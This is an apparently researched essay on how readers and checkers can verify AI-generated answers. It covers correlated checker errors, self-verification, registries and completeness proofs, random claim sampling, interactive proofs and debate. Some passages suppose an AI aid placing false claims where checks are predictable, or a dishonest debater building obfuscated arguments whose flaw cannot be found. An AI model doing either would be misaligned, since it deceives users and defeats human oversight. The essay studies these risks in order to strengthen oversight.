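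| Checks passed | Reliability if independent | Reliability if correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 98.2% |

After five checks, someone who assumed independence would expect about one wrong answer in 400. The correlated model gives about one in 21.

Later checks catch a smaller share of the wrong answers that reach them, because those answers have already passed every earlier check. In this example, the first check misses 30% of the wrong answers that reach it, the second misses 51% and the fifth misses 74%.

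Some errors may pass every check, which limits how much checking can raise reliability. If a tenth of wrong answers always pass, *m* can't fall below 0.1, so reliability can't rise above 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%, however many checks the answer passes. The migraine answer is an extreme case. If the search returned only the four favourable trials and every checker reads only those, an error caused by that search will probably pass every time. For such errors, *m* is 1 and the formula reduces to *r* = *p*.

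The limit on how many errors repeated checks can catch is hard to measure. In one of Han's simulations, a tenth of the errors passed every check. In another, a tenth had a 97% chance of passing each check. With five checks per error, the two sets of results looked almost the same.

This is a single-author preprint, and Han tested the theory only on simulated data. Han assumed the correlation of 0.3 rather than measuring it in real checkers. The formula also assumes that no check rejects a right answer. When checks do reject right answers, adding more checks can eventually make the surviving answers less reliable.

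### When the checker reads the same evidence

*FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the writer and the checker rely on the same faulty source. The researchers took 60 questions about company filings, each with a passage containing the figure that answered it, and made a copy of each passage with that figure raised or lowered by 18% or 27%. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered each question five times from the original passage and five times from the altered one. The researchers repeated the experiment on 40 questions with DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small reasoning model.

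They then compared two checks. One looked for the answer's figure in the altered passage, which the writer had also read. The other looked for it in the original.

| | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-R1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five answers, original passage | 55% | 26% |
| Agreement among five answers, altered passage | 59% | 20% |
| Majority answer right, original passage | 50% | 35% |
| Majority answer right, altered passage | 0% | 3% |
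| Errors caught by checking the altered passage | 35% | 68% |
| Errors caught by checking the original passage | 77% | 90% |

Mistral-7B's answers agreed with one another about as often when they were all wrong as when half were right, so asking the same model again would not have alerted the reader to the errors.

The check against the altered passage caught only answers with numbers that the passage did not contain, so it could not catch an answer that repeated the planted figure. The check against the original passage caught all of the same answers, plus 25 more of Mistral-7B's.

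Rajpurohit and colleagues call the 77% an upper bound because they gave the second check a passage they knew to be correct. A real aid would have to find such a source itself, and the copy it found might contain the same error.

The experiment also can't show how often the checks would reject right answers. Almost every answer based on an altered passage was wrong, so a check that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the paper reports no false-alarm rate. On the original passages, half of Mistral-7B's answers were wrong, and neither check caught any of them. A figure can appear in the passage without answering the question. Both models are small, and a larger one might detect that an altered figure doesn't fit the rest of a table.

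A similar failure happened without any planted error. When asked how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed, the researchers' own system gave sample figures for AMD, a competitor. The system's validator passed the answer because the figures matched the notes the answer came from.

A second model checking the migraine answer would likewise need a separate route to the evidence.

### Programs that fail together

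A second check adds little, even with separate evidence, if the checkers tend to make the same mistakes. Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, in which several teams separately write versions of the same program and the computer uses the majority result. The method relies on the programs failing on different inputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide whether radar reflections came from a missile that needed intercepting. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

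Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately would still make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem, and the students did name similar parts as the most difficult. The test could not have detected a fault shared by all 27 programs and the reference program.

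Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers their objections. The method's main drawback used to be the cost of writing several programs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are trying it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

### How often models share mistakes

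Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time. Some of the extra agreement probably occurs because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but a shared error is just as hard to catch when that is the cause.

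Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A model that judges answers using its own knowledge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that nine such judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller model scored 41% and Llama 51%.

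More recent models don't seem to have solved the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each pick the better of two responses for 400 prompts. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent judges is

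*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

which gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. Ten weaker judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, were worth about 3.5.

This number measures how much information the votes contain, not how often the majority is right. Strong and weak models shared few errors, so adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so a checker with different blind spots still has to be good enough to catch the errors.

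*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports evidence that seems to count against shared blind spots among AI checkers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked work against a list of requirements, their sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. But those figures may still be above chance. If two checkers each erred independently on 10% of items, both would err on 1% and at least one would err on 19%, an overlap of about 5%. Still, most of the errors in the study were not shared, so a second checker could have caught some of them.

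Forecasts are harder to check because there is no source to look up. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, but this overstates how much the models share, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Even models whose forecasts varied slightly and at random around 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors. A better sign of a shared blind spot is that all three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

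### Errors that the whole panel misses

Comparing checkers two at a time doesn't show how often they all fail together. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof of this by Josef Chen. For example, suppose three checkers each pass half of all wrong answers, and any two of them both pass a quarter, as they would if their errors were independent. A quarter of the wrong answers might fool all three checkers, while the rest fool only one, split evenly among the three. Or a quarter might fool none of them, while the rest fool exactly two, split evenly among the three pairs. Every pair looks independent in both cases, but the share of wrong answers that all three checkers pass is 25% in the first case and zero in the second.

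*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) counted such errors directly. Four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 difficult science questions and to none of 530 maths problems. On inspection, four of the six were real shared errors, each caused by a convention or rule of thumb that all the models applied, such as reporting an energy per mole. Shared errors this rare may be tolerable for exam questions, but nobody has measured how common they are for questions like the migraine one, where models might share search habits.

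### Checking one's own work

A model that checks its own answer is likely to have the same blind spots it had when writing it. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Each model also judged the others' wrong answers without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had written the answer itself.

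Hiding the first answer from the models didn't solve the problem. When they worked out the question again, they repeated the error or gave a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. A narrower check did somewhat better. The researchers had the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. In a first test, this overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. Visual questions may be unusually hard to check, since the model has to read the same image again.

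### Judging a step by the final answer

A check on the answer and a check on the reasoning can also share evidence. A common way to judge a step automatically is to have a model continue from it and see whether the model reaches the right answer. But *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an incorrect step can lead to a right answer. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is right, but crossing out the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. A check on the final answer and a check that judged the step by its result would both pass the first calculation.

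*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns against training a model with one family of judges and then testing it with the same family. It also recommends measuring how well a checker finds faulty steps separately from how well it judges answers. However, *Inducing Process Supervision* reports that rewarding a model only for judging final answers correctly also made it better at finding faulty steps.

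A reasoning aid's error may lie in how it searches for evidence. Suppose the aid reads only the favourable trials of another supplement and concludes that it works, and it does. A check based on the final answer would approve the same search method that gets the migraine question wrong.

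## Giving the reader a separate route to the evidence

In the FinVeriQA experiment, the researchers supplied a correct source to check answers against. Readers of a real aid have to find their own, and everything the aid shows them has come through an information channel that it largely controls. They can take over that channel one link at a time:

| Link | What the aid can change unseen | Separate route | Does it reveal the eight missing trials? |
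|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The words it searches for | A query the reader writes | Only if the aid's query caused the gap |
| Collection | Which documents it searches | A public registry or another index | A registry does, if it lists them |
| Ranking | Which results come first | The full list in date order, or a random sample | Only if the search found them |
| Document copy | Which version it reads or displays | A dated copy with a cryptographic fingerprint | No |
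| Summary | What it repeats, and how firmly | The original text | Not if the reader opens only the four cited papers |

A trial registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States, is a public database where researchers record their trials, ideally before recruiting any patients. Nobody knows the results then, so they can't affect which trials get an entry. A reader who searches the registry for the supplement and migraine finds twelve trials and sees that the answer covers only four. Opening the four cited papers would reveal the other eight only if those papers happened to mention them. Some registry entries have no results attached, so the reader may have to look for the papers separately, and some trials never get an entry.

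### Writing the query

Readers who write their own queries avoid the aid's wording, but their expectations still influence what they search for. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people. In one, 713 people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, rated how healthy they thought it was, and wrote a search term. Those who thought it healthier tended to write terms that leaned towards benefits (a correlation of 0.34). Only 8% said they were trying to confirm what they believed.

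The wording of a search also affects what people conclude. In another study, 674 people searched for a food or drink of their choice, but the search engine secretly replaced their terms with the name of the item plus either "health benefits" or "health risks". People who got results about benefits thought the item was healthier than those who got results about risks. The paper reports an effect size of 1.97, but its test statistic implies about 0.35, so 1.97 is probably the standard deviation.

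AI answers have the same problem. When Leung and Urminsky showed people ChatGPT's replies to slanted queries, their beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy shifted toward the slant by about half a standard deviation, even though the replies acknowledged the opposing view. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that models answering health questions from retrieved documents gave the correct answer most often when the question presumed it and least often when the question presumed the opposite.

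Writing the query before reading the answer also helps. *The Power of Framing* (2025) found that the headlines people see influence what they search for next, so someone who has just read that a supplement helps with migraine may search for its benefits. "Supplement migraine randomised trial" is a better query because it doesn't mention a result.

Scientific American reports that pointing out the bias in people's search terms did little to change their final opinions. Giving them broader results worked better, and they rated those results just as useful and relevant. An aid could broaden every search automatically, but it would again be choosing the query, so it should at least show the reader the terms it used.

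### Searching another collection

AI search tools draw on different parts of the web from ordinary search engines. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google with five AI systems on 4,706 queries. On average, 53% of the sites that Google's AI Overviews used did not appear in Google's top ten results, and 27% did not appear in the top 100. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that ordinary Google search returned a larger share of popular sites than Gemini or AI Overviews did.

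*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared the 100 sites that each search system cited most across 11,000 queries. The overlap it reports between ordinary Google results and GPT-4o mini with web search implies about 40 shared sites. GPT-4o mini took 27.3% of its citations from encyclopedias and other reference works, compared with about 10% for Google, and 0.1% from social media, compared with 13.4% for Google. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) also found little overlap between Google and four AI tools on 1,000 requests for rankings, such as the most reliable smartphones. Newer models have replaced many of these systems, so the exact percentages may have changed.

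A second tool is therefore likely to lead the reader to different pages, but not necessarily to different information. Kirsten and colleagues found that the AI systems and ordinary search each covered between 71% and 78% of the relevant topics, despite using different sites. A second web index also isn't a complete list of trials, so the reader might find two of the missing eight and not learn that six more exist.

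### When two sources are one

Two pages are separate evidence only if they don't share a source, and AI-written pages make this harder to judge. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four AI search tools 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They ran 19,154 of the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classified about 16% as AI-generated, with rates of 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

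The true share may be higher, because Pangram missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written but made no mistakes on 200 texts written by people. However, the researchers could not confirm that all 105 articles were AI-written. They also could not retrieve the text of about a quarter of the cited pages.

An AI-written page can be accurate and still add no evidence. Suppose a health blog publishes an AI summary of Trial A, and the migraine aid cites both the trial and the blog. Under the assumptions of the earlier Bayesian calculation, a reader who mistakes the blog for a fifth trial would raise the odds that the supplement works from 150:1 to 525:1. The blog's summary could also come from an earlier answer by the same aid, in which case the aid would be citing its own output.

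Developers who monitor only accuracy may not notice when most of their search results are AI-written. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) tested searches on a pool of documents in which 67% were AI-written. More than 80% of the search results were AI-written, yet the answers' accuracy stayed stable. For medical trials, registration numbers are a partial remedy, because two pages that give the same number describe the same trial.

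### Undoing the ranking

Readers tend to look at the first few results, and the order can influence them. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes earlier research in which prominent results shifted people's attitudes, often without their awareness. Readers can avoid relying on the aid's ranking by sorting the results by date or reading a random sample, as lawyers do with discarded documents. If four of twelve trials found a benefit and a reader opens three at random from the full list, the chance that all three found a benefit is 4/12 × 3/11 × 2/10, or about 2%.

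Asking the aid again is a poor substitute for a random sample. Kirsten and colleagues repeated questions that called for "yes", "no" or a mixed answer. Within five minutes, between 9% and 27% of the answers had changed, depending on the system, even with randomness set to its minimum where possible. A changed answer is a useful warning, but getting the same answer twice proves little, as with the hint test. Disagreement was easier to see in Google's ordinary results, because each AI system merged its sources into a single answer. All of Google's top ten results supported the same answer for only 16% of the questions.

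### Checking the copy and the summary

The aid may have read an old version of a paper, or a page that has since changed. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, can detect either. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one digit in the file produces a different string, and with a secure function nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same string.

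If a journal or web archive publishes a dated fingerprint of Trial A's report, the reader's software can calculate the fingerprint of the aid's copy and compare the two. If they match, the copy hasn't changed since that date, though the report itself may still be wrong. The published fingerprint has to come from a source other than the aid, since an aid that altered the report could fingerprint the altered version.

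Reading the original also lets people see any caution that the summary left out. Huang and colleagues found that tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o mini's answers without search, 1.5% with search, and 1.0% of Google's AI Overviews. Google uses a different model, so search may not explain all of the drop to 1.0%. But few people go back to the original. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew study in which people clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits.

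### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers already use a separate route to the evidence. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) describes how ten historians, ten fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluated live websites. Features that are easy to fake, such as an official-looking design, often misled the historians and students. The fact-checkers soon left an unfamiliar site to find out what other sites said about it, a practice called lateral reading, and they looked over the search results before choosing one. Some historians and students also left the site, but then clicked indiscriminately on the top results (Stanford News, 2017).

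*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* describes a trial in an American school district in which students taught the method became significantly better at judging credibility. According to Edutopia, the trial involved 499 high-school students, half of whom had six 50-minute lessons. In one task, students had to look past the professional appearance of minimumwage.com and find out who was behind it.

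The benefits of teaching lateral reading vary across studies. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, pooled 64 experiments on teaching people to assess sources. Lateral reading had an average effect size of 0.55, compared with 0.42 for all methods together, but the difference between it and the other methods was not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.093). They expect the effect in a new study of lateral reading to fall between −0.34 and 1.44.

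The gains may also fade. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* tested 2,666 German adults. Lateral reading and searching for specific claims both brought small improvements, some too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, every group had improved, including the control group, and the differences between them were no longer detectable.

Lateral reading mainly helps readers judge who is behind a page, which wouldn't help if all four migraine papers came from respected journals. A reader who left the answer and searched for the supplement might find a review that covers all twelve trials, but the results page might open with another AI summary.

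### Proving that a search result is complete

An authenticated data structure lets a server prove that it has returned every matching record. Many use a Merkle tree. To build one, the owner of the collection calculates a fingerprint for each record, combines the fingerprints in pairs, calculates a new fingerprint for each pair, and repeats the pairing until only one fingerprint, the root, is left. Changing any record changes the root, so *AQUAREUM* (2020) describes it as a "tamper-evident summary" of the contents.

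The server proves that a record belongs to the collection by sending it with the few other fingerprints needed to recalculate the root. In a test with a million records, *Overlay Indexes* (2019) found that each proof needed at most 23 points in the tree, and that checking a proof took negligible time compared with the search.

Proving that nothing is missing also requires the records to be in order. Suppose a registry sorts its trials by condition and then by treatment, and trials of this supplement for migraine are records 5,001 to 5,012. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) describes checking that the returned records are next to each other in the tree and cover the whole range. *MHOT* (2026) checks the count instead. The registry has 5,012 records up to the end of the range and 5,000 before its start, so the aid must return 12. An aid that returned only the four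 favourable trials would fail both checks.

*vChain* (2018) extends such proofs to searches that combine several conditions, such as "this supplement and migraine". If an aid used one of these methods, readers could sample the records it discarded, knowing that it hadn't removed any matching records beforehand. As with a single document, readers need to get the root from someone other than the aid. *EVeCA* (2024) makes the same point about fingerprints that a service provider supplies for its own data.

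The proof covers only a fixed collection and an exact query. It can't reveal trials that nobody registered. If a record lists the supplement only by its chemical name, a search for the brand name can miss it and the proof will still hold. The proof also doesn't show that the matching trials are relevant or well run. Many AI aids search by similarity of meaning, which has no exact boundary between matching and non-matching records. An aid could prove that it retrieved everything matching a precise registry search, but not everything a reader would want.

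### Provenance tracing

Forethought's proposal for provenance tracing would automate part of this work. Software would split documents into claims, follow each claim's citations back to the original data, and estimate how reliable each link is. It would also check for circular citations, which might reveal that the health blog's only evidence was Trial A. Public databases would store the results and let people endorse or object to individual links.

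Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle but several practical ones. The system has many parts and seems most useful at large scale, which makes it hard to start small and learn from early users. Credibility ratings are partly subjective, so people would have to trust whoever designed them. Tracing an AI's answer may require the developer's cooperation, although Forethought suggests treating AI answers without sources as weak evidence, which would give developers a reason to provide sources. Errors also accumulate, so software that follows each link correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get a chain of five links entirely right only 77% of the time.

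A reader who traced the migraine answer back to its sources would still find only the four cited trials. The other eight would appear if somebody had already linked them to the claim as opposing evidence, so the system needs contributors who look for missing evidence as well as software that follows citations.

### What each route costs the reader

Writing a neutral query before reading the answer takes almost no extra time. Searching a registry probably takes a few minutes, and finding the results of eight trials could take an afternoon. A reader who mainly wants to know whether the answer is one-sided could reasonably read three of the eight, chosen at random, instead. Reading the four cited papers in full could take just as long and would be less useful for this purpose.

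Software can check fingerprints and proofs of completeness with little effort from the reader, but journals and registries would have to publish and maintain them. For most health questions, a missing trial seems a more likely problem than a secretly altered paper, so a link to a registry should come first. Many other subjects have no registry. Someone asking whether a policing policy reduced crime may have to rely on a published review and searches of several indexes, without knowing how many studies exist.

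An aid could save time by linking directly to a registry search, but it would then be choosing the query. For example, if an answer cited four of twelve trials and the other eight had never published their results, a search limited to trials with published results would return the same four. The aid should therefore put the search terms and filters in a box that the reader can edit.

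## How many checks are enough

A reader who can check any claim still has to decide how many to check. Suppose a long answer contains 40 atomic claims and the reader has time for ten, chosen at random. That leaves 30 unchecked, and the calculation is the same as for the discard pile. If two of the 40 are false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (30/40) × (29/39) ≈ 0.44.

If only one claim is false, the chance is 1 − 30/40, or 25%.

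| False claims among 40 | Chance that ten checks catch at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 38 |
| 2 | 44% | 31 |
| 4 | 70% | 21 |
| 8 | 92% | 12 |

Random checks are good at exposing a careless answer and bad at finding a single mistake, even if the whole conclusion depends on it.

Readers can do better by checking the most important claims first. Suppose the conclusion depends on five of the 40 claims and the rest are background. A reader who checks those five, then picks five of the other 35 at random, will catch any error that affects the conclusion. The chance of catching a single background error falls from 25% to 5/35, or 14%, which is usually worth accepting. But the reader has to know which claims matter. In the migraine answer, the conclusion depends on the unstated premise that the four trials are representative, which no sample of the stated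 claims will include.

### When the aid can predict the checks

If an aid can predict that readers will open only the first ten links, it can put a false claim in the 25th sentence without being caught. This needn't be deliberate, since training that rewards answers whose first few citations hold up could produce an aid that cites accurately only at the start.

If a reader checks ten of an answer's 40 claims, choosing them at random prevents the aid from putting an error where it can predict no one will check, provided the aid has finished the answer and can't predict the draw. A single false claim then has a 25% chance of being checked, wherever it appears. No other way of choosing ten claims can guarantee a higher chance. The 40 claims' chances of being chosen always add up to ten, so at least one claim has a chance of 25% or less. If the aid has access to the method, it can put the error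 there.

If only five claims can change the conclusion and the reader checks all five, an error elsewhere can't change it, so checking the important claims works even if the checks are predictable. The reader should identify those five, though, because an aid that labels its own important claims could leave one out.

### A strong prover and a weak verifier

In computer science, an interactive proof is a procedure in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true. The verifier asks questions that the prover can't fully predict.

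Suppose a person who can't tell red from green holds two balls, and a friend claims that they are different colours. The person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the friend whether the balls were swapped. If the colours differ, the friend can always tell. If the balls are identical, the friend has to guess, and the chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. The test works only if the friend can't see the coin, because otherwise the friend could answer correctly even if the balls were identical.

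This procedure is *sound*, because it rarely accepts a false claim, and *complete*, because it accepts true ones. Neither property is guaranteed when the verifier is a language model. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a model working near the limit of its ability may reject good arguments and miss flaws in bad ones.

Classical interactive proofs also assume that the task is a fully specified calculation, but an AI's answer may depend on human judgements or on records in a database. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an earlier proof that no efficient procedure can cover every task of this kind. If the result depends on every record being right, the verifier has to check every record.

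Chen and colleagues show that far fewer checks are enough if a small share of wrong records can't change the result. Suppose a conclusion would change only if more than a tenth of the records were wrong. If the conclusion is wrong, each random check has at least a 10% chance of finding a bad record, and 29 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether there are 400 records or 400,000. When a few wrong records could change the result, asking several people each question and taking the majority answer can make the task more robust.

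Their procedures also make the prover commit to its records before the verifier chooses which ones to check. For some tasks, the prover does this by sending a checksum, a kind of fingerprint of the records, so that it can't later change a record to suit the question.

### Adding up the evidence

Zhang and colleagues adapt interactive proofs to a person reviewing an AI's claim, and account for mistakes by both. The person tracks an evidence value that starts at 1 and rises with each passed check. They accept the claim if the value reaches a threshold fixed in advance, and reject it if any check fails or the allowed checks run out first.

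How much a pass is worth depends on two numbers. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Each pass multiplies the evidence by 1/*q̄*. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold of 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. With *δ* at 5%, the threshold is 20. If *q* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.95, each pass multiplies the evidence by about 1.9, so the person accepts after five passes.

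The first theorem concerns soundness. For any false claim, and whatever the AI says,

P(accept) ≤ *δ*.

When a claim is false, each round multiplies the evidence by 1/*q̄* with probability at most *q̄* and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the evidence never grows on average. Similarly, a gambler who starts with £1 and bets at fair odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The rounds don't have to be independent, but *q* and *c* must hold whatever happened in earlier rounds. If every check shares a blind spot, *q* is 1 and further passes add no evidence.

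The second theorem concerns completeness. Let *a* be the lowest chance that an honest AI answers a question adequately, and *K* the number of rounds that it takes to reach the threshold if nothing goes wrong. For a true claim,

P(accept) ≥ *a*₁*c*₁ × *a*₂*c*₂ × … × *a*ₖ*c*ₖ, with *k* = *K*.

The chances multiply because an inadequate answer or a botched check in any round can lead to rejection.

### A schedule with 100 requirements

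Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule with ten sessions has no conflicts. The organiser first lists everything that has to be true. Each session has to suit its speakers and room, which makes ten requirements. Each of the 45 pairs of sessions has to avoid a clash of speakers and a clash of rooms, which adds 90 more.

In each round, the organiser picks one of the 100 requirements at random and checks the schedule against the original records. For example, a speaker called Lee might have a talk from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel that starts at 10:15. If the organiser picks the requirement about Lee, the check fails whatever the AI says. A schedule with one conflict passes a random check 99% of the time, so *q* is 0.99.

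If the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, *q̄* is 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991, and reaching a threshold of 20 takes 332 passes. If the organiser draws at random in a fifth of the rounds and uses the others for questions based on the conversation, it takes 1,663 passes, because under the theory only the random draws count towards the threshold.

Checking all 100 requirements once would show whether any is broken, assuming no mistakes. Random draws need more than three times as many checks, partly because the same requirement can be drawn more than once. After 100 draws, a single broken requirement still has a 37% chance of not having been drawn. Drawing without repeats, as in the example with 40 claims, would take 95 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it.

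### Why longer reviews reject more true claims

The 332 checks would also almost certainly reject a good schedule. If each check is done correctly only 90% of the time, the chance that all 332 are is less than one in a trillion. Some checks done incorrectly would still pass a good schedule, but we can't assume that in the theorem.

Zhang and colleagues give a more workable example in which each check misses at most 20% of false claims. The AI always answers adequately, and the person carries out the first check correctly 98.5% of the time. Tiredness lowers this by 0.1 percentage points with each further check. These are the resulting limits on the two kinds of error when the person accepts only if every check passes:

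| Checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 8.2% |
| 11 | under 0.001% | 19.9% |
| 12 | under 0.001% | 22.0% |

Someone who wants to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones can use any number of checks from 2 to 11. If rejecting a true claim would do serious harm, 2 is the best choice.

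The theory takes *q*, *c* and *a* as given. In the schedule example, *q* follows from the complete list of requirements, but someone would have to measure *c*, how reliably people check, and *a*, how reliably the AI answers. An average success rate isn't enough for *c*, which also has to hold when an AI presents accurate records in a confusing way. The theory also assumes that the records are correct. For the migraine answer, the reader can't derive *q* without getting a complete list of requirements from a registry.

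In the simulations, one language model questioned another, and no people took part. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to hard science questions, it accepted 67% of the right first answers and 15% of the wrong ones without change. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is even harder, it accepted 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones. The reviewing model did not use the prescribed checks or the threshold, so these figures don't test the theorems, but they suggest that a review helps little when the questions are too hard for the reviewer.

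### One step per judge

Splitting a review into small checks can help when a full check is too demanding. Zhang and colleagues consider a person checking the product of two 20 × 20 matrices (tables of numbers). Redoing the multiplication would expose any error, but the researchers assume the person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so the chance of accepting a wrong product could be as high as 6.2%. A quick randomised test misses a wrong product up to half the time, but five such tests lower the maximum chance of accepting one to 3.3%. This advantage depends on an assumed figure for how mentally demanding the full multiplication is. With half that figure, the full check has a maximum of 3.4% and is less likely to reject a correct product.

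Arguments are harder to split into checkable steps than calculations are. In an experiment on *factored evaluation*, William Saunders and colleagues at Ought (2020) had experts write true and false claims about film reviews and support them with smaller claims and quotations. Other experts added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge then saw a single step, such as a claim with the quotations behind it, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true. An argument passed only if every step seemed valid.

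The researchers collected 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments. With the best settings for combining the judges' estimates, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. But the researchers chose those settings after seeing the results, and with two other settings only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. The method also rejected some true claims because it required every step to pass. If judges approved each valid step 90% of the time, a valid four-step argument would pass only 66% of the time.

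Missing evidence was a common cause of false acceptances. Under one setting, the judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence in eight of the nine false claims that the method accepted. One claim said that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement was spreading despite a ban in China. The supporting claims said that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic take on history. The rebuttals could contain only quotations, and no quotation could show that the evidence for the claim was missing.

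### Flaws that nobody can find

An opponent can spare the judge from checking every step of an argument by pointing to the faulty one. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse a debate in which one side writes out every step of a calculation and the other names a wrong step. If the calculation consists of *s* simple logical operations, the judge has to read at most about log₂ *s* + 3 bits (0s or 1s). For a million operations, that is about 23 bits: 20 to identify the step and three to check it.

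This assumes an all-powerful opponent who can always find the error. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that human debaters could often build arguments in which both sides knew there was a flaw but neither could locate it. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number known to be the product of two primes, although nobody has published them. In one example, a dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors because it has none below some number X and none above X. At least one of those statements is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could find the factors. The debater can split each statement again in the same way, and most of the resulting steps will be true.

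Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. All 20 would also pass in an honest argument of the same length, so the judge usually sees the same result in both cases. Rejecting every long argument would keep out the honest ones along with the dishonest ones.

A debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where the flaw is. The debater keeps adding supporting claims that would probably be true if the answer were right and have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. With enough of these claims, some are probably false, but together they seem to support the answer.

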